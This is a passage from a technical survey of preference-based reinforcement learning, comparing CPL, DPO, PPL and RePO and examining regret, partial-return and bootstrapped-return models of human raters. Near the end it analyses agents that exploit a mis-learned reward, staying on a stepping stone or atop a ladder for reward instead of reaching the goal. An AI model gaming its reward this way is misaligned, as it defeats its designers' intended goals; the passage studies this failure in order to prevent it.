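
Preference Transformer learns a reward model that can take a segment's history into account, then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning. CPL clearly beat it on one dataset, roughly matched it on another, and did worse on both replay datasets, much worse on one of them.

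These results depend on a separate preference model as well as CPL. With so few labels, Hejna and colleagues first trained this model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs for CPL. The model doesn't assume that people's preferences follow regret, and its errors affect CPL's results.

The team suggested that CPL failed on the walker's replay data because the single labeler's planned rules didn't match the regret model. Poor data could also explain the failure, because CPL has no value function to help it combine the good parts of bad attempts. Yang and colleagues did not test CPL, but they found a similar weakness in DPPO, which also learns a policy without a reward model. On recordings of undirected exploration, DPPO averaged 16 out of 1,000 on four simple navigation tasks, while OPRL, which learns a reward model and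 can choose which pairs to ask about, averaged 338. Learning a policy directly isn't always a handicap, however. With human labels for a robotic hand, DPPO scored 76 on one dataset, slightly above the 70 of Yang and colleagues' own method.

### Direct preference optimization as a special case

Many developers already train language models with a close relative of CPL called direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt. In CPL's terms, the prompt is the state, each whole response is one action, and the episode then ends. With no next state, Q*(s,a) is just the reward, so A*(s,a) = r(s,a) − V*(s). Both segments start in the same state, so V*(s) cancels:

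P(a₁ ≻ a₂) = logistic( r(s,a₁) − r(s,a₂) ).

The partial-return model gives the same formula. DPO's success with language models is therefore no evidence for one preference model over the other.

DPO also keeps the new model close to a reference model, usually the one from which training started. Instead of a bonus for randomness, the agent pays a penalty for departing from the reference probabilities μ(a|s). The same derivation then gives A*(s,a) = α log [π*(a|s) / μ(a|s)], and the loss for a pair in which the rater preferred a₁ becomes

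−log logistic( α log [π(a₁|s) / μ(a₁|s)] − α log [π(a₂|s) / μ(a₂|s)] ).

Suppose α is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The scores are then 0.07 and −0.07, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is only 0.53, and training continues to widen the gap between the scores.

Summing these log-ratios over several steps gives a multi-step version of DPO, which Hejna and colleagues also tested as a variant of CPL. It could apply to whole conversations, with one step per turn, but in 2023 they knew of no dataset that compared conversations this way. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* builds on the same kind of penalty and argues that regret suits feedback on the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. A partial-return model handles such feedback poorly because a correct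 step halfway through a proof may earn no reward.

Knox and colleagues similarly reinterpret chatbots trained with a separate reward model. If raters' preferences follow regret, the number this model assigns to a response is that response's optimal advantage. Choosing the response with the highest number is then the best policy for the entire conversation, whatever the discount factor, so developers no longer need to justify ignoring later turns. The reinterpretation requires no change to the code, but it holds only if raters judge a response by its effect on the rest of the conversation, and a person comparing two isolated replies may not think that far ahead.

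### Later extensions and comparisons

Other methods have since built on CPL. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) add a label to each segment that marks it as safe or unsafe. The labels supply information that preferences lack, since a comparison between two unsafe segments shows only which one the rater dislikes less. The method starts from the version of CPL with a reference policy and scores each segment by its summed log-ratios. A second loss pushes the scores of safe segments above the dataset's average and those of unsafe segments below it. The method treats this safety loss as a constraint and adjusts its weight during training, so it needs neither a reward model nor a model of the costs of unsafe behavior. On simulated control tasks, Gong and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, including some that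 had access to the true rewards and costs.

*Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* adapts contrastive preference learning to offline datasets in which rewards are rare. A value function learned from such data can overrate situations that the data barely cover, so a method that doesn't estimate values has an advantage.

Other researchers have replaced the human rater with a model. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains policies with CPL on labels from a model that interprets images and text. *VLP* (2025) trains its own model to judge how well a video matches an instruction, and uses it to label 100 pairs per task. CPL and P-IQL both learned about as well from these labels as from labels calculated with the true reward, and sometimes better. Neither set of labels was based on regret, so CPL can be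 useful without regret-based labels, though the test doesn't show whether they would have worked better.

CPL also serves as a baseline for newer methods, often with labels that fit its assumptions. *PAWS* (2026) learns an advantage function over segments and is compared with CPL, with and without a reference policy, using 50 or 500 preferences. It uses the best available policy in place of an expert and derives the labels from that policy's log-probabilities, the quantity CPL's derivation uses to score a segment. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) reuses the six MetaWorld tasks with CPL as its main baseline and again labels 64-step segments by estimated regret. Its expert was not retrained on the recorded clips, so its labels may be noisier than the original ones, but every method learned from the same labels. The paper's main objection to CPL is that the loss ignores which policy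 produced each clip.

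## Regret measured against the policy that produced the behavior

CPL scores an action by its optimal advantage, which assumes that the agent will act as well as possible from the next step on, but the agent in the clip may not. In 2025, *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* proposed PPL, a method that scores the action by what the agent that took it could expect to achieve afterward.

### Likelihood mismatch

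Suppose a robot can leave a room by a narrow door or a wide one. A skilled policy earns 20 by taking the narrow door, while a clumsy policy gets stuck there and earns 0. Both earn 10 by taking the wide door. Raters compare two one-step clips of the same policy, one for each door, and judge each step by what that policy goes on to earn. They choose the narrow door when they watch the skilled policy and the wide door when they watch the clumsy one.

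If the clumsy policy produced three-quarters of the pairs, the wide door wins 75% of the time. CPL's data don't record which policy produced each pair, so CPL has to treat the disagreement as noise. With α at 1, it learns to take the wide door with probability 0.75. A program that was given this information could explain every answer with a single reward function, and it would learn to take the narrow door.

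The PPL paper calls this error likelihood mismatch. It argues that if a learner assumes an optimal policy produced every segment, it will mistake the effects of a poor policy for randomness in the environment. CPL never estimates how the environment behaves, so it treats those effects as noise in the preference labels instead, but the policy it learns is just as bad.

The mismatch arises only if raters judge a step by what the same agent will do next. Raters who assumed the best possible continuation would choose the narrow door in every pair, and CPL would learn to take it regardless of which agent produced the clips. CPL assumes that raters score actions by optimal advantage, but it doesn't require clips from an optimal policy. PPL therefore makes a different assumption about raters and also uses more information about the data.

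### The two definitions compared

Let b be the behavior policy, the one that produced the segment. For a single action, Knox and colleagues define regret as

V*(s) − Q*(s,a),

while PPL defines it as

V*(s) − Q^b(s,a).

In both definitions, the first term is the best expected return from the state. The second term is the expected return after the action, assuming the agent then acts optimally (Q*) or follows the behavior policy (Q^b). PPL's regret is therefore larger by Q*(s,a) − Q^b(s,a), the return the agent is expected to lose through later mistakes.

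The table shows both definitions for one-step clips that start in cell 3 of the corridor. One agent normally steps right, and the other tosses a coin at every step.

| Clip | 2022 regret | PPL regret |
|---|---|---|
| Step right by the agent that steps right | 0 | 0 |
| Step left by the same agent, as a single slip | 2 | 2 |
| Step right by the coin-tossing agent | 0 | 20 |
| Step left by the coin-tossing agent | 2 | 34 |

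After stepping right, the coin-tossing agent needs another 22 steps on average, so Q^b is −23 and the regret is −3 + 23 = 20. PPL's model predicts that raters will almost always prefer the good agent's slip to the coin-tosser's correct step. Under the 2022 model, raters prefer the correct step with probability 0.88. A clip of one step to the right looks the same whichever agent made it, so PPL's model can be accurate only if raters know or guess something about the agent that the clip doesn't show.

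The definitions also give different totals over longer clips. If the coin-tossing agent steps right twice from cell 3, PPL assigns a regret of 20 to the first step and 11 to the second, for a total of 31. But the agent's expected shortfall is 11, because it is now in cell 1 and needs 12 more steps on average instead of 1. PPL's sum is larger because it counts the same future mistakes again at every step, while each term in the 2022 sum measures only the loss from its own action.

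### From the definition to a loss

To turn this regret into a loss, PPL uses the same maximum-entropy setting as CPL. It also needs a measure of how far the behavior policy departs from the optimal one in a given state. This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(b‖π*) = Σ b(a|s) log [b(a|s) / π*(a|s)],

with the sum running over actions. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If the optimal policy steps right with probability 0.9 and the behavior policy tosses a coin, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

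The team proves that the cost of later mistakes is a sum of such divergences. A short derivation runs as follows.

1. The value of the behavior policy is V^b(s) = Σ b(a|s) [Q^b(s,a) − α log b(a|s)].
2. By the identity behind CPL, V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − α log π*(a|s) for every action, so this also holds on average over the actions that b takes.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that V*(s) − V^b(s) equals the average of Q*(s,a) − Q^b(s,a) over those actions, plus α D(b‖π*).
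4. The immediate reward is the same in Q* and Q^b, so Q*(s,a) − Q^b(s,a) is γ times the expected difference between V* and V^b in the next state. Step 3 gives that difference in terms of the state after it, and so on.

Repeating the substitution gives

Q*(s,a) − Q^b(s,a) = α D̄(b‖π*; s,a),

where D̄ is the expected discounted sum of the divergences in all the states that b visits after taking action a in state s. Since V*(s) − Q*(s,a) = −α log π*(a|s), the regret is

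V*(s) − Q^b(s,a) = −α log π*(a|s) + α D̄(b‖π*; s,a).

As in CPL, the program puts the policy it is learning, π̂, in place of the unknown π*. Each segment's score is its negated regret, S = Σ α [log π̂(a|s) − D̄(b‖π̂; s,a)], and the loss for a pair in which the rater preferred σ₁ is

−log logistic( S(σ₁) − S(σ₂) ).

The first part of each score makes the preferred actions more likely, as in CPL. The second part, called contrastive KL regularization, pulls the learned policy toward the policy that produced the preferred segment and away from the one that produced the rejected segment. If every segment came from the optimal policy, the second part disappears and the loss is the same as CPL's.

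Computing D̄ exactly would require running the behavior policy forward from every step of every segment. PPL instead averages log [π̂(a|s) / b(a|s)] over the actions recorded in the next L steps of the segment. In this version, the behavior policy's probabilities enter the score as fixed numbers. They can change how strongly a pair affects the policy, but not which actions the pair makes more or less likely. For example, if these numbers raise the score difference from 0 to 2, the pair's weight in the policy update falls from 0.5 to 0.12. An appendix also gives a version that uses the full divergence in each recorded state, where the behavior policy does affect the direction of the update.

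### A policy label for each segment

CPL needs only the compared segments and the raters' choices. PPL also needs a policy label for each segment, which gives the probability that the behavior policy assigned to each action. These labels are easy to collect when the designer's program produces the segments, since it can record the probabilities as it acts. Old recordings often lack them, and the policy of a human driver or robot operator is unknown.

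For such data, the team uses a pseudo-label that treats each segment as if a deterministic policy had produced it, so the recorded actions have probability 1. The behavior policy's probabilities then drop out of the formula, leaving CPL's score with different weights, in which the first action counts once and every action after the first L counts twice. The pseudo-labels therefore add no information about which policy produced a segment.

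### Results on the robot-arm tasks

The team tested PPL on the same six MetaWorld tasks used to test CPL. The "homogeneous" datasets contain segments from policies with a success rate of about 50%, and the "heterogeneous" ones mix these with segments from policies with a success rate of about 20%. Each kind has a dense and a sparse version, as in CPL's tests. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks.

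| Dataset | PPL | CPL | P-IQL | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous, dense | 68.2% | 50.9% | 62.7% | 58.4% |
| Homogeneous, sparse | 71.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% | 55.4% |
| Heterogeneous, dense | 57.5% | 34.1% | 52.3% | 42.7% |
| Heterogeneous, sparse | 66.2% | 40.4% | 57.8% | 44.0% |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. It beat P-IQL, which learns a reward function with the partial-return model, in only 14, but used about 6% as many parameters. P-IQL did better on all four datasets for the door-opening task, where PPL collected the highest return but often failed to open the door. The PPL team attributes this mismatch to a badly designed reward function.

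The gap between PPL and CPL was 17 to 21 points on the homogeneous datasets and 23 to 26 on the heterogeneous ones, so most of it was present without mixing policies. If likelihood mismatch explained CPL's poor results, the gap should depend heavily on mixing. The physics of these tasks also involves no randomness that a learner could mistake for bad decisions.

Something about the new data seems to have hurt CPL, which did worse than simple imitation of the preferred segments on all four datasets, although it had beaten imitation by a wide margin in its original tests. When the PPL team used CPL's original data, PPL and CPL nearly tied, scoring 65.0% and 64.0% with dense comparisons and 63.1% and 61.9% with sparse ones. The new recordings continue after the arm has succeeded, whereas the original ones stopped there, and the new labels may be noisier. The listed settings also suggest that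 the team trained CPL on the new data without dropout, which guards against overfitting, although they used dropout when they reproduced CPL's original results.

The comparison with pseudo-labels is better evidence that policy labels matter. Replacing the real labels with pseudo-labels lowered performance substantially on heterogeneous data, as the theory predicts, but only slightly on homogeneous data, so most of PPL's lead on homogeneous data didn't depend on knowing the policy.

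The team also tested PPL on five of the tasks using new clips collected during training, so the policy that produced each clip was always known. Starting from scratch, PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE with 8.8% as many parameters. PEBBLE learns a reward function and begins with a period of unsupervised practice. The results depended considerably on which pairs of clips the program selected for comparison.

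### Regret-based preference optimization for language models

In June 2026, a team that included two of PPL's developers extended the method to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They call the result regret-based preference optimization, or RePO. The state is the prompt plus the reasoning written so far, and an action is the next step of reasoning. As in direct preference optimization (DPO), the model pays a penalty for departing from a reference model, π_ref. The regret of a step becomes

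V*(s) − Q^b(s,a) = −α log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + α D̄(b‖π*; s,a).

The first term is the negative of DPO's score, and the second comes from PPL. RePO sums the negated regret over the steps of each response, again with the learned model in place of π*, and applies the same logistic loss. If the model being trained had generated the responses, the divergence would be zero and the loss would equal DPO's.

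Writing a step only adds it to the text, so the environment involves no chance. The team acknowledges that likelihood mismatch caused by random transitions can't occur here. Their main argument for regret is instead that people judge an unfinished solution by how they expect it to continue. For example, if the question is how many dozen eggs Alice eats in four weeks at three a day, a reader can see that working out 21 a week leads toward the answer.

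Some automatic labels for reasoning steps work in a similar way. A program runs a model many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. The result depends on the model, since a strong one may recover from a confusing step when a weak one would not. The behavior policy is therefore worth taking into account even when transitions are deterministic, as they can be in the two-door example.

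The team adds that shaping, including constant shifts in the reward, does not affect regret. Other methods set the reward's level by convention, for example by subtracting the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. But without discounting, such shifts cancel when a rater compares two finished responses to the same prompt, as long as no reward follows the end of a response.

### Later tokens count more

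In practice, RePO estimates the divergence from the recorded text. For step t of a response with T steps, the score is

α { log [π̂(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)] + average of log [π̂(a|s) / b(a|s)] over the remaining T − t steps }.

The recorded probabilities under b are again fixed numbers, so they affect only how much each pair counts. A version called RePO_det omits them. It is meant for cases where nobody recorded them or where the two models split text into different tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time.

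The formula gives more weight to later tokens because each token also appears in the averages for all the tokens before it. If each step is one token and a response has 200 of them, the hundredth counts 1.7 times as much as the first, and the last counts almost 7 times as much. The last tokens of a math solution usually contain the answer, so giving them more weight could help training for reasons unrelated to how people judge reasoning.

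### Benchmark results

The team trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on two sets of comparisons. The first has about 16,000 pairs of responses to general prompts, written by four other Qwen models and scored by GPT-5-mini. The second has 63,000 or 69,000 pairs of math solutions (the paper gives both numbers), in which a program marked the solution with the correct answer as preferred.

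AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a language model judge prefers the trained model's answers to a fixed competitor's. GSM8K, MATH and Minerva are sets of math problems. KTO is a training method based on prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains. The math results are averages over five random seeds, and all figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO_det |
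|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 1.7B | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| | 4B | 32.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 51.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| | 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| | 4B | 87.7 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| MATH | 1.7B | 48.9 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| | 4B | 56.3 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 64.0 |
| Minerva | 1.7B | 15.1 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
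| | 4B | 24.6 | 26.8 | 21.7 | 21.4 |

RePO beat DPO almost everywhere, often by a wide margin. It did not clearly beat KTO, which was ahead on Arena-Hard and on most of the math tests, especially with the larger model. RePO_det nearly matched RePO on math, so recording the behavior policy's probabilities made little difference there. However, all the math solutions came from one model, so the labels did not cover a mixture of policies. On the general prompts, where the responses came from four models, RePO beat RePO_det by 1.7 to 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.

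RePO_det also worked on a model from another family. After training with RePO_det on math solutions from a Qwen model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2% on GSM8K, compared with 44.5% with DPO and 61.6% with KTO. For the instruction-tuned version, RePO_det raised the MATH score from 42.2% to 46.5% but lowered the GSM8K score from 82.0% to 80.4%.

The math comparison gave RePO an advantage because the team tuned the training settings only for RePO and RePO_det, and gave both a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. DPO might have closed part of the gap with similar tuning. Every method used the same learning rate on the general prompts, so the learning rate doesn't explain the difference there.

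### Unfinished solutions

In another experiment, the team tested whether RePO has a built-in preference for finished solutions. They cut the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, from correct solutions and added pairs in which the full solution was preferred to the shortened one. With about 30,000 such pairs, DPO's score on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.7% with the smaller model and from 85.2% to 88.6% with the larger one. RePO's scores changed by less than half a point. The team concluded that RePO already has this preference, while DPO has to learn it from extra data.

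The size of DPO's improvement is uncertain. The main results list DPO at 77.3% and 87.9% on the same benchmark, apparently with the same training data and without the extra pairs. Relative to those figures, DPO gained only 0.4 and 0.8 points.

The team also tries to prove that finishing a correct solution has no more regret than the average step before it, provided the behavior policy is closer to the optimal policy than to the reference model. But the proof has a sign error, and the claim is false in general. Suppose the optimal policy produced the solution and chose the right method with probability 0.9, while the reference model would have chosen it with probability 0.5. Once the method is chosen, both write the correct answer with certainty. The first step then has an average regret of −0.37α, and the last step has a higher regret of 0. Regret can be negative here because Q leaves out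 the penalty for the action itself. The extra weight on later tokens may better explain RePO's results in this experiment.

### Do the gains show how people judge?

A poster for *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* states that modeling preferences as regret "aligns better with human judgment than reward maximization." Its example compares an action that earns 2 when 3 was possible with one that earns 1 when the alternative was 0. The poster predicts that people will prefer the second action, but it reports no experiment that tested this with people.

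Neither PPL nor RePO has been tested on human raters. GPT-5-mini and an answer checker supplied RePO's labels, and language models judged its answers to general prompts. RePO's training pairs were mostly finished responses to the same prompt. For such pairs, partial return and the 2022 version of regret predict the same preferences, just as they do for two agents that start in the same cell and both reach the goal. The benchmarks therefore don't test the claim about unfinished reasoning, which is the main argument for RePO.

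PPL's labels came from the estimated values of an expert policy, following CPL's procedure. They appear to measure regret against optimal behavior after each action, as in the 2022 definition, rather than against what the behavior policy would have done. So PPL beat CPL on labels that fit CPL's assumption better than PPL's. This result supports PPL's loss function, but it can't show that PPL models the rater better.

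Good benchmark scores are weak evidence about how raters judge. If RePO's results supported the idea that people judge by regret, KTO's would support prospect theory at least as well. *RePO* (2025), an unrelated method with the same name, short for "ReLU-based preference optimization", beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with three different models, mainly by ignoring pairs that the model already separates well. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared synthetic labels with crowdsourced ones on simulated standing, walking and running, and found that the two sets didn't have to agree strongly to produce policies that performed similarly.

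A direct test of PPL's assumption would show people footage of either a competent or a clumsy agent, then ask them to rate the same clips. If raters judge an action by what the agent will do next, they should rate it lower when the agent is clumsy. In the closest existing evidence, a dog-training experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, participants instead rated the same step higher after watching a bad dog than after watching a good one, though they may have been praising the bad dog's improvement.

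## Raters with mistaken beliefs

The strongest objection to the regret model is that raters often don't know how the environment works or what the best behavior in it is. Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy make this objection in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, pointing out that people build AI systems partly to help with decisions they can't make well themselves. Regret can be hard to compute even for a program that has the true reward function. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* assumes regret-based preferences in its theory but simulates its labels from the total rewards of trajectories.

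Collecting more comparisons tends to average out a rater's random errors, but not the errors caused by a mistaken belief, which pushes every answer that depends on it in the same direction.

### A rater who thinks the grid wraps around

Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot that should reach a treasure in a grid as quickly as possible. In one clip, the robot takes one step left, into a dead end. In the other, it takes two steps right, toward the treasure. A rater who knows the layout prefers the second clip, but a rater who thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right prefers the first.

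The same mistake in the corridor shows how a regret learner interprets such answers. Suppose the rater wants the agent to reach the goal quickly, with a reward of −1 per step, but thinks that stepping left from cell 6 leads straight to the goal.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True V* | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| V* according to the rater | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

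This rater sees no regret in stepping left from cells 4, 5 and 6, and a regret of 1, 2 and 2 in stepping right from them. The program models the wall as solid and is built on the assumption that the rater knows it is. Only a reward function that makes walking to the wall the best thing to do can then explain the answers. One that fits perfectly gives 0 for each step left from these cells and a penalty for each step right. If an agent trained on this function starts in cell 5, it walks to the wall and pushes against it forever. Choosing another reward function wouldn't help, because every one that fits the answers has the same optimal actions.

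With unlimited data, the agent does exactly what the rater would have advised. This removes much of the reason for learning a reward function, which is to let the agent find better ways of reaching the goal than the rater knows.

Restricting the set of candidate rewards can limit the damage from a rater's mistaken beliefs. If the designer requires every step in the corridor to have the same reward, no candidate fits all the answers. When the rater compares left with right equally often in each cell, the best fit is about −0.07 per step, because the answers from the two halves of the corridor nearly cancel. The agent then walks to the goal from every cell, but under the learned reward this is only slightly better than the alternatives.

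### Bootstrapped return

Marklund and Van Roy propose a different score for a segment that ends in state sₙ:

bootstrapped return(σ) = Σr + V(sₙ).

V is the rater's estimate of the reward the agent will collect after the clip ends. It can be wrong, and it doesn't have to assume optimal behavior. The usual logistic rule turns the scores into probabilities. The program fits both V and r to the comparisons, whereas the similar score that Knox and colleagues considered uses a V computed from the reward.

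From cell 5, the mistaken rater gives a step left a score of −1 + (−1) = −2 and a step right a score of −1 + (−3) = −4, so the rater prefers the step left with probability 0.88. The program can fit this preference by giving cell 6 a high value, without making steps to the left rewarding in themselves.

The program can separate the two explanations using clips that end in the same cell, because V cancels. Suppose one agent steps left twice from cell 3 and ends in cell 5, while another starts in cell 5, steps left and then steps back. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a rater who goes by bootstrapped return chooses between them at random, whatever they believe about the wall. The false reward function that sent the agent to the wall gives these clips −1 and −2 and predicts that the rater will prefer the first with probability 0.73, so the rater's indifference rules that function out.

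If all clips have the same length, the program still can't distinguish a reward of −1 per step from +1, just as with partial return. Marklund and Van Roy's theory allows clips of any length. A rater who compares a one-step clip with a three-step clip that ends in the same cell prefers the shorter one with probability 0.88, which shows that the reward per step is negative.

### Two axioms and a theorem

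To justify the formula, Marklund and Van Roy assume that a rater ultimately cares about endless futures and lotteries over them. Nobody can watch an endless future, so a program has to learn the rater's preferences from clips. Two axioms connect the clips to these preferences.

- Some reward function expresses the rater's preferences between lotteries over endless futures.
- The rater prefers one clip to another exactly when the rater prefers the future they imagine following it. One policy and one set of transition probabilities generate all these imagined futures, and both can be wrong.

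Under these axioms, the alignment theorem guarantees that some pair of functions (r, V) reproduces all the rater's preferences between clips through bootstrapped return. It also guarantees that r in any such pair represents the rater's preferences over endless futures.

The second part is the important one because it means false beliefs can't distort r in any way that matters. The proof subtracts the long-run average the rater expects from each reward. If one rater expects an average of 0.9 per step and another expects 0.2, their relative rewards differ by 0.7 everywhere, but this constant difference doesn't change the ranking of endless futures. Everything else the raters disagree about goes into V.

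The theorem holds for any pattern of mistakes, as long as the rater chooses the preferred clip more than half the time. This is consistent with the earlier gamble, where error-free comparisons of single outcomes couldn't show whether the risk was worth taking, because long clips can contain several outcomes. If the agent can repeat the gamble, a clip with one win and one loss totals 1 when the prize is 11 and −1 when it is 9. Comparing it with a clip of two safe choices, which totals 0, shows whether the risk is worth taking.

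The second axiom also requires the rater to believe that a clip has only a temporary effect on where the agent spends its time. This excludes a rater who thinks one early mistake could permanently trap the agent in a bad state. Taken literally, it also excludes raters who follow partial return, because they ignore the future. Marklund and Van Roy include them by adding a fictitious state with no rewards. A partial-return rater then behaves like someone who imagines that the agent goes there as soon as the clip ends.

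### Two raters with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on a five-by-five grid with two simulated raters. Both raters want a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. Each step in that corner earns 1, and each step elsewhere earns 0. Both expect the robot to move closer to the goal 90% of the time and stay put otherwise. One also believes that the grid wraps around, and so places a high value on all the corners. The raters compared random three-step clips by bootstrapped return, and the program fitted one reward and one value to each cell, or 50 numbers in total.

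The program recovered the shared reward function from either rater's answers. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error (root mean squared) down to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per pair, so one person would need 13 to 21 hours to provide that many comparisons for a grid of 25 cells. The team had made the problem harder than necessary by removing every pair of clips that ended in the same state.

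Multiplying one rater's value estimates by 2, 4 and 8 slowed learning considerably, and each increase made the reward harder to recover. The logistic rule explains why. If two clips differ by 1 in reward and end in equally good states, the reward difference raises the probability that the rater prefers the higher-reward clip from 0.5 to 0.73, which is easy to detect. If that clip also ends in a state worth 8 more, the same reward difference raises the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9999. In practice, the value of a state is often much larger than any single reward, because it adds up many of them.

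Showing only pairs of clips that end in the same state removes this problem, and it sped up learning most when the values were largest. Knox and colleagues had already noted that end values cancel in such pairs. Pairs that also start in the same state would be better still. When transitions are deterministic and the rater judges by outcomes, partial return, bootstrapped return and deterministic regret all predict the same preference for such a pair, and errors in the estimated values cancel at both ends. These pairs are easy to produce in a grid but may be rare in recordings of a robot.

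### Which learner survives which rater

Marklund and Van Roy also studied what happens when the program uses the wrong model. The table shows whether unlimited comparisons are certain to produce a reward function that matches the rater's goals in the real environment. The results for programs using regret assume that the program has the true transition probabilities.

| What the rater scores | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
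|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the other models in every row. Setting V to 0 lets it handle partial-return raters, and also regret raters with correct beliefs if it learns the optimal advantages as rewards.

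When a rater has mistaken beliefs, the program can separate goals from beliefs if the rater judges by bootstrapped return, but not if they judge by regret, as the rater in the original objection does. Suppose a clip shows the agent pushing against the wall in cell 6. The regret rater judges the action by where they expected it to lead and finds nothing wrong with it. The other rater judges it by where the agent ended up, which is still cell 6 with a step wasted. A real person who watched the agent hit the wall would probably stop believing in the shortcut, which neither model allows for. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modeling raters who revise their beliefs as they watch.

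The table also shows that regret learning can fail with a partial-return rater. A task with two states illustrates this. In the good state, staying gives a reward of −0.1 and moving to the bad state gives 0. In the bad state, either action gives −1. The best policy is to stay in the good state for −0.1 per step, because an agent that keeps switching receives −1 every second step, or −0.5 on average. But a rater who compares one-step clips by partial return prefers moving out of the good state with probability 0.52. The regret program therefore estimates that moving is optimal and that staying has a regret of 0.1, so its agent leaves the good state whenever it is there.

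This calculation assumes that both clips in a pair start in the same state. Marklund and Van Roy sample the clips uniformly and still conclude that the program must rank moving above staying, which doesn't follow. When the rater also compares clips from different states, their dislike of the bad state raises both good-state advantages to their limit of 0. The best fit is then a tie, and the agent leaves the good state about half the time. The agent misses the best policy in both cases. This failure agrees with the simulations in which the regret model learned poorly from partial-return labels, but it would matter more if people ignored where a clip ends.

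The regret program's failure with bootstrapped-return raters is less informative, because the proof uses a rater whose value estimates are all zero, which is equivalent to a partial-return rater. With correct value estimates, the regret and bootstrapped-return models agree whenever both clips start in the same state and the environment is deterministic.

### When a program mistakes value for reward

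The remaining failure in the table affects the most common learning method, which assumes that raters follow partial return. If they follow bootstrapped return instead, the program has to attribute the value of a clip's end state to reward, so what it learns depends on which pairs it is trained on. Suppose action a has a reward of 0 and action b has a reward of 0.5, but the clip of a happens to end in a state worth 1 and the clip of b in a state worth −1. The rater prefers the clip of a with probability 0.82. If this pair comes up often enough, the program will learn that a has the higher reward.

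*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example of how badly this can turn out. In the first state, an agent receives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with probability 1/15. Leaving takes it to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can move to a goal with a reward of 20, which returns it to the first state. The best policy keeps going around this loop and averages a reward of 1.1 per step.

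Suppose raters compare transitions from the same state, and the program learns one reward for each state. The learned reward then equals the state's value plus a constant. If the waiting state's reward is set to 0, the stepping stone's is 16.8 and the goal's is 18.9. The agent can collect 16.8 on every step by staying on the stepping stone, compared with an average of 2.1 for going around the loop. So it stays and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result, even though the raters have no false beliefs.

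With these numbers, a learned reward that is 87% true reward and only 13% value is enough to keep the agent on the stepping stone. The paper proves that any fixed share of value has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The theorem covers only this three-state task, but the paper describes similar behavior in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward function stayed at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use to reach a key.

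Exact optimal advantages are safe to use as rewards because they subtract the value of the starting state, so an agent gains nothing by staying in a good state. Subjects in the 2022 study gave the starting state's value about half that weight, which puts them between this safe case and the dangerous case where it gets no weight.

### What bootstrapped return gives up

Learning V from the comparisons doubled the number of unknowns in the five-by-five grid, but the program doesn't need the transition probabilities or stored policies required to learn a reward from regret.

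Bootstrapped return also scores outcomes instead of decisions, so a rater who thought the earlier gamble was unwise could not express that by judging a single clip of it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their change in expected return as a close relative of bootstrapped return that assumes optimal play and known transitions. Their experiments couldn't test mistaken beliefs because the team taught subjects how the grid worked.

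Another weakness is that bootstrapped return ignores where a clip starts. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, but they don't discuss the ambiguity this creates. The program could then add potential shaping to the reward and adjust the two value terms so that its predictions stay the same. The same ambiguity arises without the extra term if both clips in every pair share a starting state. Shaping does no harm while the environment stays the same, but the program would no longer have separated the rater's goals from their beliefs, so an agent in a changed environment could again follow the rater's mistakes.

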